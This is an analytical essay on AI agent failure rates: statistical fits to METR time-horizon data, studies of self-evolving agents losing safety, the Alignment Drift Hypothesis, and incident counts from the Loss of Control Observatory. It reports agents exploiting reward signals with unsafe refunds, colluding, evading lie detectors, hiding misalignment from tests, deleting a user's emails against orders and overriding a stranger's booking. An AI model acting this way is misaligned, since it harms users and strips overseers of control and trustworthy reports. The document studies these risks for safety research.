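In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data to test Ord's constant-rate model. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Hamilton took this to mean that the hazard falls as a task goes on, and falls faster for people, perhaps because they correct their errors better. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but k showed no clear trend with capability.

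The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven others. If we read both as survival curves, their shapes imply a falling hazard, so the tie does not support the constant-rate model.

Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February because these fits put k significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since adding a parameter never makes a curve fit worse.

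The change matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. If that horizon is one hour, a constant hazard implies 6% success on four-hour tasks, while a k of 0.6 implies 20%. But the longest task on which the agent succeeds 99% of the time shrinks from 52 seconds to three seconds. A k of 0.6 also puts the 80% horizon at 0.15 times the 50% horizon, within the range of 0.10 to 0.23 for recent models. Ord warned that the 99% horizon remains very uncertain, because the Weibull estimate is a twentieth of the logistic estimate and there is no way to tell from the data which is right.

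Hamilton and Ord had each noticed a problem with reading these curves as hazards. Hamilton cautioned that longer tasks in METR's data also tend to be harder, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Ord pointed out in a footnote to the original half-life paper that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Averaging over them would make the hazard seem to fall even if it were constant within every task. He also noted in that paper that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which could explain why it falls off more slowly. He did not return to either point in the February post.

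### How a mixture produces a falling curve

Suppose a company launches 1,000 deployments of an agent and shuts down any that fail. Half are fragile, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per day, and half are robust, with a constant hazard of 0.001 per day. The company cannot tell which are which.

| Day | Fragile deployments still running | Robust deployments still running | Average hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|
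| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.0055 |
| 100 | 184 | 452 | 0.0036 |
| 200 | 68 | 409 | 0.0023 |
| 500 | 3 | 303 | 0.0011 |

The average hazard falls by 80% in 500 days, though no deployment improves. The decline comes entirely from frailty, the hidden difference between the two groups, as it did with the misconfigured agents in the burn-in example.

The average hazard can fall even if every deployment is getting more dangerous. If both hazards in the example doubled every 500 days, each deployment's hazard would be 66% higher after a year, but the average among the survivors would have fallen from 0.0055 to 0.0019. The average would start to rise soon afterwards, once few fragile deployments were left, but a company that looked only at the first year would see the failure rate fall steadily.

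*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000; first published in 1963) examines records of air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. The combined records seemed to show that the failure rate fell with time, but when Proschan analysed each plane separately, the rate was constant. The apparent decline came from differences between planes.

Vaupel and Yashin's *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985) shows that a mixture of two groups can even produce the whole bathtub curve, with "a group of lemons" responsible for the early failures. In its example, one group has a constant hazard and the other a rising one, so no unit's hazard ever falls.

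For some purposes the cause of the decline doesn't matter. A company that wants to know how many of its surviving deployments will fail next month can use the average hazard among them, as long as nothing changes. But if it launches another 1,000 deployments, their average hazard will start at 0.0055 again. And if it relaxes supervision of the survivors because they seem to have matured, it will be wrong about the reason they survived, since no individual deployment has become less likely to fail.

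### Uncertainty about a single system

The estimated hazard of a single system can fall for the same reason. Suppose an observer thinks a deployment is equally likely to be fragile or robust. After 200 days without a failure, the observer's probability that it is fragile drops from 50% to 14%, and their estimate of its hazard from 0.0055 to 0.0023. After 500 days the estimate is 0.0011. These figures match the table because the observer is in effect averaging over the deployments this one might be.

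*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that uncertainty about the size of a hazard can explain why things that have lasted a long time often have a long future ahead of them. This can happen even if the hazard is constant or rising, though people usually assume it must be falling. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no opinion about the size of a constant failure rate, is an extreme case. After t0 years without a failure, this observer estimates the hazard at 1/t0 per year, so the estimate halves whenever the failure-free period doubles.

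The observer is right to lower the estimate, because a clean record is evidence that the system was fairly safe all along. That is a good reason to trust it with more of the same work, but it doesn't show that the system has become safer over time.

### Which hazards fit METR's curves

The units in METR's data are tasks rather than deployments. A failure curve plots success against task length, so it combines easy and hard tasks at every length.

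The tasks clearly differ. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%. They also found that tasks that take a human half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, whereas difficulty rises fairly steadily at other lengths. If the curve were read as a survival curve, the range from two minutes to half an hour would look like a long stretch of low hazard, but that may only reflect which tasks METR chose.

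Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much these differences matter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that Moss's model probably overstates the gap because it treats errors in the task times as differences in difficulty. METR had no usable human timing for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

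Zhao worked out in November 2026 what such curves can show about the hazard within a task. In Zhao's model, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task of length t is

exp(-Z × (t/s)^k),

where Z is the task's hidden difficulty and k is the shape of the hazard within the task. Z varies from task to task, but its distribution is the same at every length.

Differences in Z can make the combined curve flatter but not steeper, so a fitted Weibull shape gives only a lower limit for k. If the fitted shape is 0.6, the true k could be 0.6 or higher, and the hazard within each task could fall, stay constant or rise sharply. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards but differed in difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's value for any leading model.

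The same argument applies to METR's logistic curves. Zhao shows that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within tasks could rise, fall or stay constant. If the ratio is more than a quarter, the hazard must rise, at least in this model. The ratios for recent AI systems are all below a quarter, so they are not evidence that the hazard is falling. Measuring the curves more precisely would not reveal the direction, because all three kinds of hazard can produce exactly the same curve.

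Repeated runs of the same task can separate them. If one run succeeds with probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². Squaring the probability doubles the cumulative hazard, and so does making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. Two runs on tasks of one length therefore both succeed as often as single runs succeed on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. That factor is 2 if the hazard is constant (k = 1) and 1.41 if k is 2.

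The table uses one of Zhao's examples, in which three different hazards give the same single-run curve. It shows the results for tasks at the agent's 50% horizon.

| Hazard within each task | k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |

If the hazard rises within tasks, the curve will be steep unless the tasks differ a lot in difficulty. When they differ that much, repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result.

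### Are the first steps of a long task as hard as a short task?

Repeated runs identify k, but k describes the hazard within a task only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but higher in longer ones, at 0.1 per hour in a one-hour task, 0.2 in a two-hour task and 0.4 in a four-hour task. The agent then succeeds on 90%, 67% and 20% of these tasks. It would have the same success rates if every task followed a single hazard that started at zero and rose by 0.2 per hour each hour. Zhao proves that results recorded only at the end of each task generally cannot distinguish cases like these with any statistical method. Such results can rule out the prefix assumption only in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks.

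Testing the assumption requires measuring success partway through a task. Zhao gave models chains of simple calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a 24-step task, so Zhao could compare success on the same steps. Each of the four experiments used 100 new chains, with eight runs of each chain at each length. Zhao fixed the main tests in advance but did not deposit them in an outside registry.

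| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in success on the shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
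| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The assumption failed every time. In the pilot, 87% of runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 72% when it continued to step 48.

The longer lists of numbers seem to be the main cause. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B lists for 48 steps but asked for only the first 24 results, success on those steps was 11.5 points lower than with the short lists. Asking for all 48 results made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop. The extra numbers added only 144 tokens (small chunks of text) to Qwen's input, far below the lengths at which researchers usually study such problems. A longer real task may also start with longer instructions or more files, which could make its first steps harder in the same way.

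The checkpoints also let Zhao study the hazard within a run without the prefix assumption. If the average hazard does not rise during a 48-step run, the chance of completing all 48 steps is at least the square of the chance of completing the first 24. In the pilot, the success rate was 49.5 points below that minimum on average, so the hazard accumulated faster in the second half for at least some chains. The other experiments gave the same result, though the shortfall for gpt-oss-20b was only 13 points.

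When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate returned to that of a short task. One would expect a similar recovery from opening a new session after a model's performance has declined over a long one. But the new task also had shorter lists, so the experiment does not show which change helped. The models were small, and a chain of arithmetic is very different from an agent's usual work, so the experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail but do not show that it fails in METR's tasks.

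### What repeated runs show in METR's data

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. None of the more than 600 combinations of model and method gave a 95% interval for k entirely below 1. The repeated runs therefore provided no evidence of a falling hazard, although the single-run curves had seemed to show one for every model.

The results for leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) mostly suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the estimate of k for GPT-5 was about 2.2, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 3.8.

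| Runs or tasks used | Older release: leading models with k clearly above 1 | Newer release: leading models with k clearly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people had actually timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Runs launched in the same batch may share a technical fault, which would make their results agree more often and raise the estimate of k. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this problem, but only five leading models in the newer release had enough such runs. A more serious weakness, shown in the last row, is that the rising hazard disappears in the newer release when Zhao leaves out tasks whose length is only an estimate. It isn't clear why.

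Zhao cites another analysis of the same runs, by Merlet Echavarría, with a similar result. It compares an agent's ordinary 50% horizon with the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. If the hazard were constant, the second length would be a quarter of the first, but it was more than 40%, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6. An anonymous paper under review also used repeated runs and found values of k above 1. All three analyses use METR's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would provide.

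Even a reliable k above 1 could mean either that the hazard rises as an agent gets further into a task, perhaps because its errors build up, or that longer tasks are harder from the start. Zhao's arithmetic experiments make the second more plausible, because the model did worse on the same early steps when the task was longer.

The Weibull fits were therefore not a good reason for Ord to give up the constant-rate hypothesis, nor are they good evidence against the idea that long sessions make a model more likely to fail. The repeated runs give some reason to doubt a constant rate, but they suggest that the hazard may rise as an agent continues, whereas the Weibull fits suggested that it falls.

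### Evidence that a deployment has become safer

A falling failure rate among the surviving agents in a deployed fleet is not evidence that any one of them has become safer. To find out whether one has, a company needs to compare each deployment's failure rate with its own earlier rate, as Proschan did with the jets.

The simplest way to tell whether individual deployments are failing less often is to record every minor failure with the deployment's identity and age. Suppose 100 deployments average six permission violations each in their first 100 days and three in the next 100. If all 100 remain in use and do the same kind of work, selection cannot explain the fall. But if the company removes deployments that fail, it can't just compare the early and late records of those that remain. They were kept because their early records were unusually good, so they may seem to get worse even if their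 hazard is constant.

A company could also save a copy of each deployment at launch, with its original memory, tools and settings. After 200 days, it could run the copy beside the surviving deployment and randomly divide new work between them, a comparison that would be impossible with aircraft. If the copy failed just as rarely, the deployment was probably robust from the start. If it failed more often, the deployment had become safer with age, at least for current work. If it failed less often, that would be a sign that the deployment had become more dangerous.

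This comparison needs a lot of use if failures are rare. If 100 pairs run for 100 days and the saved copies have a hazard of 0.001 per day, the expected number of failures among the copies is ten. If age had halved the hazard, the older deployments would have about five, a difference that chance could easily produce. Five times as much use would give about 50 failures and 25, which would be fairly convincing.

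Companies can also give each deployment the same set of test tasks at several ages and run each task more than once. If they cannot, they should at least compare deployments with similar customers, permissions and work. Comparing one-month pilots with year-long deployments would require assuming that the first month is equally hard in both, which is a version of the prefix assumption. That may be wrong if customers give more demanding work to agents they intend to keep.

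None of these comparisons works directly for an irreversible catastrophe, so a company would have to rely on less serious failures with the same causes.

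## Whether systems that learn and self-modify become less safe

*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that learn from their work with copies that do not, giving each version 3,435 attempts at tasks from a stress test. The agents that had learned failed on safety in 1,105 attempts (32%) and the unchanged copies in 833 (24%). Both versions failed on 591 of the same tasks. Another 514 failures occurred only with learning and 242 only without it, so learning prevented some failures but added about twice as many. It also made the agents better at their work in all but one of the set-ups.

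A single comparison like this can't show whether the hazard jumps once and then levels off or keeps rising. If it keeps rising, each month's record becomes less reliable for predicting the next month's hazard. Researchers have to test the same agent repeatedly as it learns to tell which pattern it follows.

### Changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four kinds of change separately. To test changes to weights, they used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model generates coding problems and trains on its own solutions. They ran it for 200 steps on two versions of a small Qwen model, testing the models every ten steps with a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses declined steadily, even though the coding problems contained nothing openly harmful.

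They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks it has recently failed. Before this training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards it did neither reliably. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

Memory made a simulated customer-service agent suddenly less safe. The agent worked for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60, then got much worse. Its logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. One agent and ten queries per test are too few to show how common such jumps are, but nothing in the first 50 rounds would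 have predicted this one.

To test tool reuse, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool and save it. In the second, using that tool carelessly could cause a security problem. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The test had no control group, however, and an agent that wrote new code each time might make the same mistakes.

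In the workflow test, an automatic search tried 20 rounds of changes to a coding agent's procedure. With the best-performing procedure, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%. This procedure generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer, and for a malicious request that was often the most dangerous one. This test compared only the first and last procedures, and the tool test compared only two tasks, so neither shows how safety changed step by step.

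### Learning only from harmless tasks

The clearest curves come from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested seven models with fixed weights, so only the agents' memories changed. In a simulated household, each agent worked through harmless tasks, stored lessons from them and looked up the three most relevant ones when needed. Every 20 steps, they tested the agent on hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on an alarm clock and switching it on.

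The agents carried out more of these instructions soon after they started learning. The rates then levelled off, and none returned to its original level. With learning, GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 30.1% to 36.8%.

A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of about the same length. The rates were 23.4% for GPT-4o and 26.8% for Claude, much closer to the starting rates. The content of the lessons therefore seems to have caused most of the rise.

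Zhao and colleagues reviewed cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to get a task done and did not cover when to refuse. But in 18% to 39% of the household test cases, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly taught the agent to format its answer correctly, which removed an obstacle to completing the task. Part of the rise in unsafe responses therefore came from greater competence rather than a greater willingness to do harm.

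The agent always looks up three lessons, which may explain the plateau. Once it has three relevant ones, further work changes which lessons it sees but not how many. Agents behaved less safely when they were allowed to look up more lessons at a time.

Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent for more than 800 steps and describe its safety as continuing to decline. Its rate of unsafe behaviour rose slowly, from about 52% to just over 55%. With a few hundred test cases, chance could produce a rise nearly as large.

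### Plateaus and thresholds

The decline in safety caused by changes to weights can level off too. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families through 500 steps of self-training with two methods. At first the models refused 96–99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at 70–75%. The experiment by Shao and colleagues stopped at 200 steps, so the steady decline it found may have been the early part of a similar curve.

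In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for a threshold beyond which bad behaviour sustains itself. In their first experiment, they trained a small model to use a coding tool for hard mathematics problems, then showed it more and more easy problems that it could solve without the tool. The model lost points for using the tool. After five rounds, one version used it on 17% of hard problems, down from 57%, and its accuracy on those problems fell from 59% to 45%.

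Han and colleagues' figures show a gradual decline that was fastest in the first two rounds, although they call it a tipping point. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use also fell at first and then stayed roughly level. Reluctance to use a coding tool is also very different from causing harm.

The researchers built a threshold into the rules of their second experiment. In each of three rounds, eight agents chose whether to collude. If enough did, the colluders gained 20%. Otherwise they lost 20%, while those who stayed out kept what they had. All eight then saw what the others had done. Early successes encouraged more collusion when success required two or four colluders, and early failures discouraged it when success required six or eight.

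When collusion required four agents, training against it cut the initial rate from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%. If eight agents each colluded independently with a probability of 35.7%, at least four would collude 31% of the time, but at least six would do so only 3% of the time. The same agents could therefore be fairly safe where collusion requires six of them, yet drift into it where four are enough.

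### What the tests measure

Most of these experiments measure how often an agent obeys a harmful request. The hazard also depends on how often people make such requests. If one task in a thousand is harmful, a rise in compliance from 21.2% to 27.9% adds 67 failures per million tasks.

The refund experiment is closer to spontaneous failure, since the agent chose a bad action without being told to. Shao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with a record of past actions and their ratings. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring advice had earned good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. No model responded unsafely without the records, but with them several leading models did so in more than 60% of cases.

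Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran a similar test on 11 newer models. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 13% without the records to 66% with them. GPT-5.2 responded unsafely in none of the customer-service cases without the records and in all of them with the records, but its rate in finance stayed at zero. Not every model showed the effect, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four areas.

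The researchers gave the agents memories of past successes that pointed towards the wrong action, so the tests show what a misleading memory can do but not how often agents form one. The two studies also share several authors and much of their method, so the second is not an independent replication.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the tool tests. Saved tools led to unsafe results in 24% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, compared with zero before the agents could save tools. But the test counts only failures in which an agent reuses a saved tool, so an agent without any would score zero however badly it behaved. In a separate test, agents searching online for useful code accepted 82% to 95% of the projects they found that contained hidden malicious code. This is a serious weakness, but it exists as soon as an agent may install outside code and need not grow with experience.

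### Whether safeguards restored safety

The simplest safeguard is a reminder, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. This helped in most of the tests but rarely restored safety to its original level.

| Test | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful requests refused | 99% | 54% | 67% |
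| Coding agent with a new workflow (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful requests refused | 36% | 6% | 13% |
| Seven models with misleading records (Shao and colleagues) | Unsafe responses | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Eleven newer models with misleading records (Liu and colleagues) | Unsafe responses | 13% | 66% | 53% |

Reminders worked better against malicious code, but not for every model. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 95% of the malicious projects without a reminder and 3% with one, while Seed-OSS accepted 89% either way. Extra safety training after Absolute-Zero restored little safety, raising one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

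Zhao and colleagues tried storing refusals of harmful tasks among the agents' lessons. This limited the decline in safety, but the agents also began to refuse harmless tasks.

Testing each update before the agent keeps it seems more promising. *DoppelVet* (2026) followed agents through ten generations of self-modification with monitoring and rollback switched off. Without vetting, 47% of runs accepted at least one harmful update and 30% became less safe at some point, but only 8% were still less safe at the end. Most runs that became less safe therefore recovered on their own, presumably because later updates replaced the harmful ones. When the researchers vetted each update with their own method, 0.4% of runs became less safe at some point and none were less safe at the end. The method also kept about 90% of the opportunities for safe updates.

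*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which measured losses of ability rather than safety, is less encouraging. Safeguards cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but they also rejected 16.5% of the improvements. Tests at the time of an update agreed with later results on new tasks only about 56% of the time, so the safeguards worked mainly by making the agents accept fewer changes. Severe losses were concentrated in a few runs while average performance could improve, so a fleet's average could hide a few agents that had become much worse.

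### An experiment in which safety did not decline

Liu and colleagues also studied agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran for 48 hours on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then tested four models with both the original file and a version that one agent had rewritten, using 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages.

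35 of the 120 attacks succeeded with the original file, and 24 did with the rewritten one. Chance could explain much of the improvement, and a single rewritten file is a small sample, but no model became less safe.

The researchers attribute the result to what the agents had been reading. About a third of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety, so the agents had many warnings to learn from. In the household experiment, the agents' lessons were about completing tasks. Learning may therefore make an agent safer or less safe depending on what it learns from, which an operator can partly control.

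### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

The longest of these experiments ran for a little over 800 steps. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, November 2025) considers what might happen over many more. Its Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment using fixed, imperfect tests.

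An aligned system has been compared to a warm pot in a cold room. The pot's heat is concentrated in one place, and random motion tends to spread it out. Alignment may similarly be a special arrangement of weights and memories that random changes tend to destroy. A developer can correct the drift that tests detect, but any drift they miss remains after each correction.

Clymer and colleagues point out that hidden misalignment is also a special arrangement, so drift towards it needs a further explanation. One possible explanation is that a system can be misaligned and appear aligned in far more ways than it can be aligned. Gradual changes would also have to be able to turn an aligned system into a misaligned one that appears aligned without hurting performance, and long training would have to favour the larger group of states. They knew of no tests of these claims.

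Evidence is mixed on whether systems that learn and self-modify become less safe. Researchers have observed agents' goals drifting during long tasks, and have found that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Training a model against a lie detector can also make the detector less effective. On the other hand, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers had not trained it to be harmless or honest, mostly showed benign reasoning. Most known cases of misalignment also looked like characters from the training data or behaviour that training had rewarded, not like goals a model had arrived at by chance.

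Their own experiment was inconclusive. They trained two models on ordinary instructions and tested whether the models would break the law to protect themselves. Llama 3 70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so.

They concluded that the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents but might describe more powerful ones better. Later experiments don't seem to overturn this. An agent that refuses fewer harmful requests has lost some of its safety training but hasn't acquired a hidden goal of its own.

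### Why the hazard could fall while hidden misalignment grows

To see how fast drift might happen, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that all start out aligned. Each agent has a fixed chance of becoming misaligned at each step, and it is either detectable or undetectable if it does. Every step then has three stages:

1. Some aligned agents become misaligned, according to their individual chances.
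2. Developers remove the misaligned agents that they can detect.
3. New aligned agents replace them, with traits drawn from the existing population.

Agents that drift quickly tend to disappear early, leaving mostly agents that drift slowly. After n steps, most of the remaining agents are ones that take more than n steps to drift. Their average time to drift therefore grows in proportion to n, and the hazard falls roughly as 1/n. The cumulative hazard keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of time.

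A simpler example shows where the remaining danger builds up. Suppose half of the 10,000 agents have a 10% chance of drifting at each step and half have a 0.1% chance. A tenth of each group would be undetectable if they drifted, and every replacement copies the traits of a random survivor.

| Step | Average chance that an aligned agent drifts | Agents caught in the next step | Misaligned agents nobody has detected |
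|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 455 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 230 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 12 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 7 | 18% |

By step 50, the developers are catching 97% fewer agents than at the start. Aligned agents really have become less likely to drift, because replacements inherit the traits of survivors. But one agent in ten is now misaligned and undetected, and the hazard of such an agent causing a catastrophe has been rising since the start.

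The speed of this process depends on the agents developers start with. In the original simulation, drift slowed quickly when many agents had almost no tendency to drift, but undetectable misalignment had longer to accumulate when there were few such agents. Nobody has measured how the tendency to drift is distributed among real agents.

The model also assumes that developers never improve their detectors. Clymer and colleagues expect AI to help more and more with detection, though agents may also get better at hiding. In their second model, training against a detector can gradually teach a system to evade it, unless evading it also makes the system worse at its task.

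### Does a 1% loss per generation add up to 40%?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that tiny safety losses can compound into large ones. If safety compliance falls by 1% in each generation, which an ordinary check could easily miss, the total loss after 50 generations is about 40% (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). But they offer no data showing that real losses follow this pattern.

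The result depends heavily on whether the 1% applies to the share of dangerous situations an agent handles safely or to its failure rate. Suppose the agent at first handles 99% of these situations safely. If that share falls by 1% of its value in each generation, it reaches 60% after 50 generations, and the failure rate rises from 1% to 40%. If instead the failure rate grows by 1% of its value in each generation, it rises only from 1% to 1.6% after 50 generations.

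The self-training experiment with 500 steps allows a rough test of the compounding argument. The share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from about 97% to about 80% in the first 200 steps. At the same proportional rate, it would have fallen to about 60% after 500 steps. It fell only to 70–75%, so the decline slowed. The ten-generation experiment fits the compounding argument even less well, because most of the runs that became less safe later recovered.

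Losses would compound if each generation started from the previous one, lost a similar proportion of its safety and never regained any. An agent that keeps training on its own output without outside checks could come close to this. They would not compound in several other cases:

- The changes have a limited effect, as when an agent can look up only three lessons at a time.
- Later changes overwrite earlier ones, or gains in safety offset the losses. If 25 generations each gained 1% and 25 each lost 1%, the net loss would be only 0.25%.
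- Developers compare every new version with the original and reject it if too much safety has gone.

Suppose developers reject any version that is more than 5% less safe than the original. If each generation became 1% less safe, they would accept five generations and reject the sixth. If they instead compared each version only with the one before and allowed a 2% loss, they would accept all 50. Comparing with the original also makes losses easier to detect. Developers testing 1,000 requests could easily miss a fall from 99% to 98%, but a fall from 99% to 94% would be obvious. However, an agent whose misalignment the test can't detect would pass in every generation.

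## What incident counts can show about a rising hazard

Experiments on learning agents can reveal only the failures that testers look for. The other main source of evidence is failures in real use, and published counts of these rose steeply in 2026. A count can rise because agents have become more likely to fail, because people use them more, or because people report a larger share of failures.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

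The most relevant count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory searches the social network X for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The Observatory also counts behaviour that is only covert or only contrary to what people intended, such as deleting files against instructions.

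The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts, including the screenshots, and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 5 meant that something related to scheming was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, and 895 posts scored 5 or higher.

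Many of these posts described the same events. For example, 112 were about an agent that deleted a user's emails and ignored orders to stop. Merging such duplicates left 698 incidents.

Two human reviewers and Claude scored 52 posts as a check on the scoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. The comparison favors Claude a little, because an average of two people's scores is less erratic than one person's. A bigger concern is that 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts as an incident. If users learned to post fuller screenshots, many cases that would once have scored 4 would now be counted, even if the agents behaved as before.

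The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32 days, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, and the number of posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. Growth in complaints about AI therefore cannot account for the whole rise in incidents.

### How much of the rise could come from more use?

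The number of incidents that reach the Observatory is the product of three things:

incidents posted = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents that someone posts with good evidence.

Only the middle one of the three terms is a hazard rate. Their growth factors multiply to 4.9. If the 1.7-fold rise in posts about scheming means that people became 1.7 times as likely to post an incident, then the growth factors for agent use and the hazard must multiply to 2.9. A 2.9-fold growth in agent use would therefore explain the rest of the rise without any change in the hazard.

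| Growth in agent use | Hazard, if reporting rose 1.7-fold | Hazard, if reporting did not change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.9 times as high | 3.3 times as high |
| 2.9-fold | Unchanged | 1.7 times as high |
| 4.9-fold | 42% lower | Unchanged |

Either assumption about reporting could be wrong. Posts about scheming may have become more common only because more people were using agents. Or people may have become much more eager to post good evidence in particular, in which case reporting grew more than 1.7-fold.

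The two 32-day periods began 120 days apart, so use would have had to double about every 79 days to grow 2.9-fold. That is fast, but not implausible for products this new. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine AI models released during the study, many designed for agents. They also list OpenClaw, an open-source agent program whose use grew from nothing after its release in November 2025. The researchers accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise. Their method cannot count the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. Developers could settle much of the question by publishing how many agent sessions or tool calls they handled each month.

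### Later counts

The Observatory's later figures do not show steady growth. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 338 in the 30 days to 7 August. The June count works out to 5.3 a day, half the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, while the count for the 30 days to 7 August works out to 11.3 a day, slightly above that peak.

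Agent use probably did not halve between March and June. If it didn't, either agents failed less often for a while or people posted fewer of the failures. A hazard that halves in three months and doubles in the next would be odd on any of the four views, so changes in what people noticed and posted probably explain a good part of both the fall and the rise.

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory now classifies a growing share of incidents as more severe, although most still do little harm. In one recent case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its user could have the place.

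The share of incidents that are severe is in one way better evidence of a rising hazard than the total, because growth in use should increase mild and severe incidents in the same proportion and leave the share unchanged. But the share would also rise if people stopped posting mild incidents once those became familiar. Most of this year's cases came from software developers, so the count is weak evidence about agents in other kinds of work.

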